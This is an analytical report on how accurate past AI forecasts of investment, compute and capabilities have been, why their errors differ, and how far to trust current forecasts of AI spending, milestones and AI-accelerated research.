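The estimate depends heavily on *k*. The first Llama generation gives a fivefold gain, the second a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. Including statistical error, Ho and colleagues consider anything from no gain to a fiftyfold gain possible. Even the difference between threefold and sixfold gains a year compounds to a factor of 32 over five years.

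There may also be no single rate to find, because some improvements, such as the transformer, save more compute in large runs than in small ones. As an invented example, suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to *C*^−0.05 with an old method and *C*^−0.06 with a new one, and the two methods are equally good at 10²⁰ FLOP. Above that point, the new method saves a larger share of compute as runs get larger.

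| Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method needs for the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | None |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP | 2.5-fold |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.3-fold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 16-fold |

A researcher who compared the methods at 10²⁰ FLOP would report no progress. A developer who already had the new method would see the saving grow from 2.5-fold to 16-fold just by scaling up from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

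Forecasters usually multiply the growth in compute by a separate rate of algorithmic progress, as Cotra did. But if the compute saved by better algorithms depends on scale, faster growth in compute also raises measured algorithmic progress, and slower growth reduces it. Ho and colleagues raised this possibility but did not have enough data to test it, so their sixfold estimate assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress is the same at every scale.

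## Explanations for the difference, tested against the record

Input forecasts were more reliable only if their errors were smaller on some common measure. So far this report has given errors as multiples of FLOP, percentage points, probabilities and dollars. For a quantity that grows fivefold a year, a sevenfold error equals little more than a year of growth, though it sounds much worse than an error of seven percentage points.

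Existing reliability ratings don't settle the matter. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends and capital investment as highly robust signals and specific dates for advanced AI as weak ones. They note under their table that the ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict particular dates.

### The errors in months

For a quantity that grows steadily, the conversion into time is

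error in years = ln(result ÷ forecast) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected three AI companies to reach $16 billion in combined revenue. Actual revenue was 1.9 times as high, in a year when it grew 4.8-fold. At that growth rate, revenue passed $16 billion about five months (0.41 years) before respondents expected.

In the table, "too late" means the forecast date came after the real one. For benchmarks, the calculation assumes that scores rose steadily over the year, either in percentage points or along an S-shaped curve.

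| Forecast | Kind | Made how far ahead | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts: capital expenditure in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Input | 1 year | 7–8, too late |
| AI Digest: RE-Bench and FrontierMath | Capability | 1 year | Under 1, too late |
| AI Digest: OSWorld | Capability | 1 year | 3, too late |
| AI Digest: Cybench | Capability | 1 year | 5–6, too late |
| AI Digest: SWE-bench Verified | Capability | 1 year | 3–13, too early |
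| AI Digest: revenue | Impact | 1 year | 5, too late |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Capability | A few months | At least 6, too early |
| *AI 2027*: training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Input | 10 months | About 15, too early |
| Superforecasters: cost of the largest training run | Input | 2 years | 23–32, too late |
| Metaculus public: largest training run | Input | 3 years | 14–18, too late |
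| Metaculus professionals: largest training run | Input | 3 years | 19–25, too late |
| Cotra: physical compute of the largest run | Input | 5 years | Within about 3 either way |
| Cotra: algorithmic progress | Link from inputs to capability | 5 years | 21–51, too late |

When forecasting one year ahead, the survey's volunteers missed the benchmarks by three to five months on average, while professional analysts missed capital expenditure by seven or eight months. Generalists' forecasts of the largest training run, made two or three years ahead, were one to three years too late. Even in *AI 2027*, whose compute predictions were mostly on schedule, the forecast for a single training run had a larger error than the one for SWE-bench. Of the forecasts in the table, only Cotra's were clearly more accurate for inputs than for capabilities.

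The ranges reflect uncertainty about growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four- to sixfold a year. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the cost of training at 3.5-fold a year, while the estimate used earlier to check Cotra's model was about 2.5-fold. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from Crox's pessimistic 1.5-fold to Ho and colleagues' sixfold.

Some of the conversions are also doubtful because training compute rises in jumps, so a smooth growth rate only approximates the date when it passed a given level. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, training it took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than the Metaculus public's median forecast for 2025. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was well above that median. Going by these two dates, the forecast was 10 to 24 months too late.

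The timing error is harder to measure when a forecast was too high, because the forecast level may not have been reached yet. The 15-month error for the *AI 2027* training run assumes that the largest run will grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's level. If developers keep using their compute for other things, the error could be much larger.

The accuracy of the SWE-bench forecast depends on the starting score. The actual gain was 56% of what respondents expected when measured from o3's score of 71.7%, but 78% when measured from the 55% that the survey first listed. Epoch AI notes that some respondents seem to have reasoned from the lower figure, because the organisers updated it only several weeks after the survey opened.

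The definition of a term can determine whether a forecast was too early or too late. Aschenbrenner forecast a cluster of a million H100 equivalents in 2026, and Epoch AI now estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has 1.5 million. His date was about four months too late if a whole site counts as a cluster, but it may have been too early if all the chips must work on one job.

### Spending that is already under way

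The most common explanation for accurate forecasts of investment and compute is that companies commit money long before they spend it. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so many of the sites due in 2027 and 2028 are already visible. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site, for example, to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

If visibility explains the difference, forecasts of total spending should be good for about two years, and the people who can see the most should forecast best. Companies' own guidance for 2026 fits this explanation, since the initial guidance from three of them was only 11% too low. Analysts' forecasts fit it poorly. Analysts could see the construction sites and question the executives, but spending exceeded their forecasts by 30–47% three years in a row. Perhaps this is because commitments set a minimum for spending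 but don't show what companies will add later.

Inside knowledge of future projects can also mislead. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalls that by 1975 he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years. Moore, who writes that he "knew too much," delayed the change in his forecast by five years because Intel had several generations of a new kind of memory chip in development. Those chips turned out to lose data when stray radiation hit them, and the slowdown began at once.

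Visibility cannot explain Cotra's success in forecasting physical compute, because no construction in 2020 indicated how much compute a 2025 training run would use. It does help explain the failed forecasts of 2022, when nobody outside OpenAI could see what GPT-4 had cost.

### A handful of decision-makers

Industry concentration doesn't explain why forecasts of investment and compute were more reliable than forecasts of capability. A few companies do most of the spending, so a forecaster needs to anticipate the decisions of only a few boards. But equally few companies set most benchmark records, so if concentration made spending predictable, it should make scores predictable too.

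Concentration can also make a quantity harder to forecast, because changes of plan are less likely to average out among a few buyers than among hundreds acting independently. One company's decision can then make a forecast wrong, as OpenAI's did when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

The companies that decide global spending also do not fully determine how much compute AI developers can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. They cannot do this indefinitely, because once their share is large, their growth will depend on total production. Annual capital expenditure on AI is already approaching $1 trillion. Someone who forecast global investment perfectly could still misjudge how much compute the leading labs have.

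### Errors that multiply

Cotra's model multiplies spending by computation per dollar, then by the gain from better methods. Each factor brings its own error. For a product *Y* of several factors *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, the errors combine as

Var(ln *Y*) = Σ Var(ln *X*ᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(ln *X*ᵢ, ln *X*ⱼ)

Var is the variance, which measures how widely errors spread. Cov is the covariance, counted once for each pair of factors. It is positive if their errors tend to go in the same direction and negative if they tend to offset each other. If the errors are unrelated, the covariances are zero and every extra factor makes the result more uncertain.

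In an invented example, a forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of 2 about spending, 1.5 about computation per dollar, 2 about the share of compute that goes into one training run, and 4 about algorithmic progress. The first three determine physical compute, and all four determine effective compute. Converting these errors into months requires growth rates, which are assumed here to be fivefold a year for physical compute and, with another threefold from better methods, 15-fold a year for effective compute.

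| | Physical compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error if the errors are unrelated | 2.9-fold | 5.7-fold |
| The same error in time | 8 months | 8 months |
| Error if all factors err in the same direction | 6-fold | 24-fold |
| The same error in time | 13 months | 14 months |

Effective compute is harder to forecast than physical compute when error is measured as a multiple, but no harder when error is measured in months, because effective compute grows faster. This is a weakness in the usual version of the argument, which counts the extra steps in the forecast without accounting for the faster growth.

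Estimating how much effective compute a capability requires makes the forecast date much less certain, because this step adds error without adding growth. If the forecaster in the example is also typically wrong about the requirement by a factor of 100, the error in the date rises from 8 months to 22. Cotra's distribution for the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, equivalent to 17 years of progress even at 15-fold growth a year.

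The variance argument is therefore strong for milestones that nobody has reached, such as transformative AI or a superhuman coder, but weak for a benchmark one year ahead, because a forecaster can skip the chain and extend the past scores. This is supported by Krajewski and colleagues' experiments, where predicting scores directly from compute gave about a third as much error as predicting loss first.

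Unrelated errors should make some forecasts too high and others too low, as happened with the survey's benchmarks. But the superforecasters of 2022 underestimated nearly everything about AI, so their errors must have had something in common. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with the values Epoch AI uses in its own model.

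| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 2.2- to 5.6-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |

The figures for algorithms are inferred from forecasts about a single image-recognition task, so they may understate what participants expected for language models. Still, the superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts in both rows, and a model that multiplies the two would have compounded the errors.

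Cotra's forecasts of spending and computation per dollar erred in opposite directions, so her forecast of physical compute was only about 1.5 times too high.

Combining forecasts can also expose a mistake that is hard to notice in any one of them. Moore describes a 1964 panel of semiconductor executives. One predicted that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year, another that a single silicon wafer would hold 250,000 gates, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together these imply that the industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. Moore had considered the gates-per-wafer forecast ridiculous, but the industry achieved it. The mistake was the forecast of 750 million gates a year, which greatly underestimated demand.

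### Tests that change

Apart from inflation, a dollar of spending means much the same from year to year, while the meaning of a percentage point on a benchmark changes. Sarma and colleagues use the MMLU exam as an example. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but then leading models clustered in the high 80s, where their scores barely distinguished them. Developers also train towards popular tests, and some questions leak into the training data.

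Replacing a test that has become too easy breaks the trend. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gaps between models were about the same on both tests when measured on a scale designed for percentages, but nearly twice as large on MMLU-Pro when measured on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who wants to continue the old trend on the new test has to choose a scale, and can't tell from the data which is right. Most of the evidence also comes from one organization, METR, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's collection, so a flaw in its methods would affect nearly three-quarters of them.

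Forecasters may not understand a test's scale. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the theoretical maximum on a scale where a human expert scores 1. On SWE-bench, some assumed that scores would climb quickly to a ceiling of about 90%. The models Epoch AI had run had together solved 87% of the problems, so a model that reached the median forecast of 88% would have to solve slightly more problems than all of them combined.

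Changes in the tests can produce errors in both directions, which matches the survey. But they do little to explain the largest capability errors of 2022, because the superforecasters gave low probabilities to results on four tests and models then achieved those results on the same tests.

The units used to measure inputs aren't always stable either. Computation per dollar, for example, depends on the market as well as on engineering. Prieto attributes the largest errors in compute forecasts in the AI Progress Tournament to jumps in the price of graphics chips, caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

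Training compute has a fixed unit, but outsiders often have to guess the number. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and bases it largely on how the model compares with others. It derived its figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra partly from the model's benchmark scores, so that compute estimate is partly a measure of capability. Stable units are therefore an advantage mainly for forecasts of audited spending and visible data centres.

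### Forgiving scores

Lenient scoring could also make forecasts of inputs look more reliable, because forecasters often state inputs in orders of magnitude. The Metaculus public's forecast of training compute was 7.6 times too low but still "within an order of magnitude".

If generous scoring explains the apparent advantage of input forecasts, that advantage should disappear when the same rule is applied to capability forecasts. The State of AI Report posed both kinds as yes-or-no questions, and 50% of its input forecasts were full hits, compared with 78% of its capability forecasts. This is consistent with the explanation, though the samples are small. The AI Futures Project also used a single rule, the pace multiplier, but found the opposite. Compute was mostly on schedule, while the other results lagged on average, although revenue was slightly ahead. Cotra's forecast of physical compute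 was close enough to count as accurate without generous scoring.

A more elaborate score counts how often forecasts beat one that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range. In the AI Progress Tournament, about 70% did. Even someone who knew the exact odds for the sum of two dice would beat an even spread only two-thirds of the time, as Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus pointed out in a comment on Prieto's analysis. The score depends on the quantity being forecast as well as on the forecaster's skill, so it is a poor basis for comparing compute with benchmarks.

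### Forecasts that cause investment

Some forecasts help to bring about what they predict. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) draws on sociological research into how promises about a technology attract money, talent and legitimacy, which make the promises more likely to come true. Such an effect would favour forecasts of investment and compute over forecasts of capability, because investors who expect powerful AI can raise spending within months, but their expectations can't make a model pass a test.

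The standard example is Moore's law, which the Computer History Museum's *1965* calls a self-fulfilling prophecy that drove the semiconductor industry. According to Moore, companies at first did not explicitly consider the pace of progress in chips, then recognised the pattern and deliberately tried to continue it. An industry roadmap set a goal of one new generation of manufacturing technology every three years, and its publication led companies to move every two years to get ahead of their competitors.

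Moore's original forecast succeeded before anyone treated it as a target. In 1965, Moore extended a line through a few points and predicted that the number of components per chip would grow from about 60 to about 60,000 in ten years. The data stayed close to the line, and the name "Moore's law" came only afterwards. Becoming a target may have helped the trend last, but it doesn't explain why the original forecast was right. *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (Axios, 2025) also points out that Moore's law eventually reached physical limits, which a target can't remove.

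For AI, the evidence is indirect. Companies spent far more than the analysts' consensus, even though the people who finance them follow it closely, which suggests that published spending forecasts did not control spending. Expectations about capability are a more plausible cause. OpenAI planned to spend more in 2026 than the fictional company in *AI 2027*, even though capabilities had fallen behind the scenario during 2025. But its revenue was also growing rapidly and its rivals were expanding, and either would be a reason to buy chips regardless of forecasts.

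### Which forecasts people cite, and who made them

In his 1975 talk, Moore also noted that silicon wafers had been growing about as fast as the chips cut from them and said this could be expected to continue. A colleague later worked out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. The largest wafers in use when Moore told the story were about 12 inches across. People rarely mention this failed forecast when they argue that hardware trends are predictable.

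Moore's law owes some of its reputation to selective memory. Mollick (2006) argues that it looks like one accurate prediction because people kept revising it. The doubling time changed from one year to two, and a popular version uses 18 months. By the early 1980s, people had also changed which chips they counted, applying the law to memory chips and leaving out microprocessors, which would have fallen below the curve.

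Selection may also explain why forecasts of AI investment and compute look reliable. People who say that investment and compute followed the forecasts usually have Aschenbrenner or *AI 2027* in mind. They seldom mention the superforecasters' forecast of a $35 million training run, the Metaculus forecasts of supercomputer speed, or the billion-dollar run that the State of AI Report predicted too soon. Tournaments count the failures along with the successes, and the pattern disappears there, as it should if selection creates it.

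Six of the sources considered here allow a comparison of the same people's forecasts of inputs and capabilities. The input forecasts were clearly more accurate in two, Cotra's report and *AI 2027*, though Cotra's report counts only if algorithmic progress is used as a proxy for capability. Aschenbrenner's record shows no clear difference. Both kinds of forecast were much too low in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and they erred in opposite directions in the AI Progress Tournament. In the State of AI Report, the capability forecasts were more accurate.

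Selective memory can't fully explain the difference. The AI Futures Project graded all 15 of its numerical predictions for 2025, and those about compute were still more accurate than those about capability.

The forecasters' beliefs matter too. Cotra, Aschenbrenner and Dean all thought that much more compute would produce much better AI and that companies would therefore pay for it, but most generalist forecasters in 2022 did not. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 and the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 were for nearly the same quantity, so the difference between them can't be explained by inputs being easier to forecast. Cotra had the advantage of expecting developers to keep scaling up.

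If beliefs about scaling explain the record, believers should forecast investment and compute well and, when wrong about capability, overestimate it. Sceptics should underestimate all three. The superforecasters and *AI 2027* fit this pattern. Cotra doesn't, because she expected spending to soar but assumed slow algorithmic progress. AI Digest's survey doesn't fit well either, since respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Belief in scaling seems to explain differences between groups of forecasters better than differences within a group.

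Groups of forecasters also learn over time. An analysis of 64 Metaculus questions in 2021 found weak evidence that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. Two years later, Prieto was about 80% confident that they had been underestimating progress on benchmarks, but thought they had probably become more bullish since. A finding about one group in one period may therefore be a poor guide to how predictable capabilities are.

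### How well each explanation holds up

Generalists badly underestimated inputs, and errors about capability went in both directions. These two facts are particularly hard to reconcile with the usual claim. The table ranks the explanations by overall support and shows which can account for these facts.

| Explanation | Generalists' low input forecasts | Capability errors in both directions | Support |
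|---|---|---|---|
| People who expected scaling made the input forecasts that others cite | Yes | Partly: believers guess too high and sceptics too low | Strong |
| People forget failed input forecasts | Explains why few cite them | No | Strong, but not sufficient |
| Capability depends on more uncertain steps | Only if errors share a cause | Yes | Strong for distant milestones, weak for benchmarks a year ahead |
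| Companies commit spending in advance | No | No | Moderate, for total spending up to two years ahead |
| Benchmarks saturate or change | No | Yes | Moderate |
| Scoring in orders of magnitude is lenient | No | No | Mixed |
| Forecasts cause investment | No | No | Plausible, with little direct evidence |
| Few firms decide | No | No | Weak, because it applies equally to capability |

The first two explanations are about people, and neither implies that inputs are easier to forecast. If inputs are easier to forecast, the reason must lie in the quantities themselves. The best candidates are that companies commit to spending in advance and that nobody knows how much compute future capabilities will require. Both are reasons to expect next year's total spending to be easier to forecast than the arrival of a kind of AI that nobody has yet built. They give little reason to trust a forecast of the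 largest training run three years ahead over a forecast of next year's benchmark scores.

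## How far to trust forecasts now in circulation

Forecasters broadly agree that inputs will keep growing for the next few years, but their dates for human-level AI differ by more than 20 years. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes projections for the largest data centres through 2028, and the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, covers possible developments to 2030. The capability forecasts come from Lifland and colleagues, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and the forecasting group Sentinel, whose new date appears in Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

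| What | Forecaster | When |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 million H100 equivalents at Meta's Hyperion site | Epoch AI | January 2028 |
| Training compute up to 125 times higher | International AI Safety Report | 2030 |
| AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 |
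| Superhuman AI | Sentinel | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Companies should give firmer guidance for 2027 in January, as they did for 2026 a year earlier. Until then, the simplest forecast of spending is that the previous year's growth will repeat. That rule would have been accurate to within about 10% in both 2025 and 2026, and it puts spending by the largest cloud companies at about $1.45 trillion in 2027.

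The AGI dates in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* are conditional on AGI arriving at all. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. The overall chance of AGI by 2039 is therefore about 20%. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that a harder milestone will be reached more than a decade before then.

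Experts in the same survey expected progress to slow. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the experts' median forecast was 2030. Analysts made a similar assumption in their low forecasts of capital expenditure. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

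The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second AI Digest survey, which closed in January 2026. The survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion, so most of it can be graded within weeks.

### Two forecasts due around January 2028

Epoch AI's date for Hyperion and Lifland and colleagues' date for a superhuman AI researcher fall close together, which makes them a convenient pair.

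The best evidence on when Hyperion will be ready is how closely other sites have kept to schedule. The Abilene campus took about 19 months instead of 15. If Hyperion's remaining 13 months stretch by the same ratio, the site will be ready in April 2028. Abilene's second building was up to six months late, and a six-month delay at Hyperion would mean July 2028. But Colossus 2 grew faster than Epoch AI had projected, so a plausible range is late 2027 to July 2028. The evidence is thin, and Epoch AI may already allow for some delay where Abilene's developer did not. Epoch AI's estimate of working capacity could also be wrong, as it was for Abilene.

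The date for the AI researcher is much less certain. Lifland and colleagues define the milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They estimated the date in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs gives late 2027.
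- Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate of current acceleration.

These results agree fairly well, but several rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it, so they could share an error.

The forecasters' own revisions are a better guide to the uncertainty. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's programmers, an easier milestone, was late 2029. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Three months later they concluded that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, although even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that pace at less than 4%.

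Kokotajlo's expected date moved by at least two years in under a year. If the error were equally large in the other direction, the AI researcher would arrive at the end of 2029, so a plausible range is early 2027 to late 2029. That range is about four times as wide as the one for Hyperion, and it could still be too narrow.

It may also be hard to tell when the milestone has been reached, since no company is likely to dismiss its researchers to test this. Even evaluators with inside access struggle to tell whether such thresholds have been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could say only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

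### Right about spending, wrong about AI

Suppose a forecaster predicts both $1 trillion of spending and a superhuman AI researcher, and the spending arrives on time. How much more should anyone believe the second prediction? By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(spending on time | capability forecast right) ÷ P(spending on time | capability forecast wrong)

Say a reader gave the capability forecast a 30% chance, and thought the spending 90% likely if that forecast was right and 70% likely if it was wrong. The correct spending forecast raises the 30% to only 36%. (These numbers are invented.)

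The ratio is close to one because companies can spend this much even if superhuman AI is not near. Covello of Goldman Sachs doubted that AI investment would pay off, even though his own bank forecast $1 trillion of such investment.

Predicting capability from compute adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI warns that relaxing dubious statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that most of that progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

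Accurate benchmark forecasts are weak evidence for any particular arrival date for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project observed that the good benchmark forecasts in the 2025 AI Digest survey would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. But respondents who gave later dates predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who gave earlier ones, so their scores gave almost no reason to prefer one date to another.

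The project's staff did well in that survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Each did worst, compared with other forecasters, on questions where he had expected too much progress. These results are a good reason to take their one-year benchmark forecasts seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts of when AI will replace researchers.

### Why a general discount would not work

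*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year, and executives have often predicted advances too early. But extending the timeline of every capability forecast by 50% would have made many of them less accurate, as examples from Todd and the expert panel show.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025: 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
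| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Panel experts: time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | September 2026 |

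The researchers' date was almost 30 years away. Stretching it by half would have moved it to about 2069.

Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Events they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. The right correction therefore depends on who made the forecast, and for superforecasters and most academic researchers it means moving the predicted date earlier.

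These errors are correlated, though, because one unexpected acceleration can make dozens of forecasts too low at once. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says many of his early forecasts were too low because he had put them halfway between the old trend and the new one. If progress slowed in 2027, raising forecasts to correct for these errors would make them worse.

### Chips, sites and money

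Chip production is already growing more slowly than some projections assume. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The stock cannot keep growing faster than the sales that add to it, so its growth should fall towards 2.5-fold a year unless sales speed up. After four years, a stock growing 3.3-fold a year would be about three times as large as one growing 2.5-fold.

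Sales could speed up. The total computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But Epoch AI thinks much faster growth in compute production would require dramatic economic changes, because companies already spend so much.

For training compute to grow 125-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, it would have to grow 3.3-fold a year. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would rise 39-fold over the same period, so the largest training run would need about three times its present share of new chips. That is physically possible because final training runs use a small share of developers' compute. But developers would have to choose to do it, and since GPT-4.5 they have mostly put their compute elsewhere. Epoch AI also finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it,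 which gives developers another reason to use compute to serve customers.

Power shortages and local opposition are more likely to make forecasts for named sites wrong than forecasts of total capacity, because developers can build elsewhere. The total would fall short only if developers ran out of places that had enough power and would accept data centres. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so refusals in late 2026 would mostly affect capacity due at the end of 2028 or later.

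A shortfall in revenue could stop growth everywhere at once. If the largest cloud companies spend $777 billion in 2026 and $1.45 trillion in 2027, and spread each year's cost over four years, the two years together would cost about $557 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year from July 2026 to reach that level by the end of 2027. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) puts frontier companies' revenue growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in part of 2026.

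This test is crude. Some of the spending has nothing to do with AI, the cloud companies have other customers, and the calculation leaves out electricity and staff. But it suggests that spending can keep rising at its recent rate only if revenue also grows very fast. Anthropic is in a comfortable position for now. Todd puts its annualised revenue in September at around $65 billion, and You puts its compute spending at close to $40 billion a year.

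Customers will keep paying more only if models keep becoming more useful. So a long-range spending forecast depends on a capability forecast, and a disappointing year for AI could make both wrong.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies or governments could also decide to slow AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, his sequel proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists these as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

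Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to projects such as alignment.

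The six-week delay is small for a forecaster, though Amodei calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the delay makes the largest run on a given date about 17% smaller, far less than the error in any outside estimate. The delay matters more as evidence that a leading company will hold back a training run for safety, a possibility the forecasts in the table mostly leave out. Lifland and colleagues explicitly assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a serious one would leave their forecast untested.

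A slowdown need not reduce spending. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log how they use their chips, publish the shares every two weeks or so, and let outside auditors check them. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The company could buy as many chips as forecasters expected while using less than a third as many for capabilities research as it otherwise would.

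The effect on progress can be estimated with a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour stays the same and research compute falls to 20/66 of its former level, progress slows to about 58% of its former rate. Someone who forecast the company's spending perfectly and inferred its progress from that would be far too optimistic.

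### When AI does more of the research

AI that speeds up its own development would cause the opposite error. METR's staff spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on staffing, training compute and the performance of unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

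The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

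METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it. If METR is right about compute, even someone who knew the size of every Anthropic training run would have missed the acceleration.

Tadepalli disputes that share. Excluding training compute still leaves research compute, which Anthropic uses to test ideas. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many experiments, the company has a strong incentive to buy twice as much compute to run them. In the formula above, doubling both inputs doubles progress, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so AI's share falls from 80% to 44%.

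Lifland and colleagues' 1.7-fold speed-up, which put reality ahead of *AI 2027*, assumes the 80% share. With a 44% share and an overall speed-up of two, AI would speed up progress only 1.36-fold (2^0.44), which would put reality slightly behind the scenario.

Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. If the company could get more research compute only by taking chips away from customers, it may have added less than Tadepalli infers, and AI would deserve more of the credit for the gain. One could also credit AI with the whole gain by arguing that the extra compute was worth buying only because AI had made researchers more productive.

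Evidence about labour alone doesn't settle the question. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Greenblatt's formula implies that doubling labour with no extra compute would make progress 1.46 times as fast.

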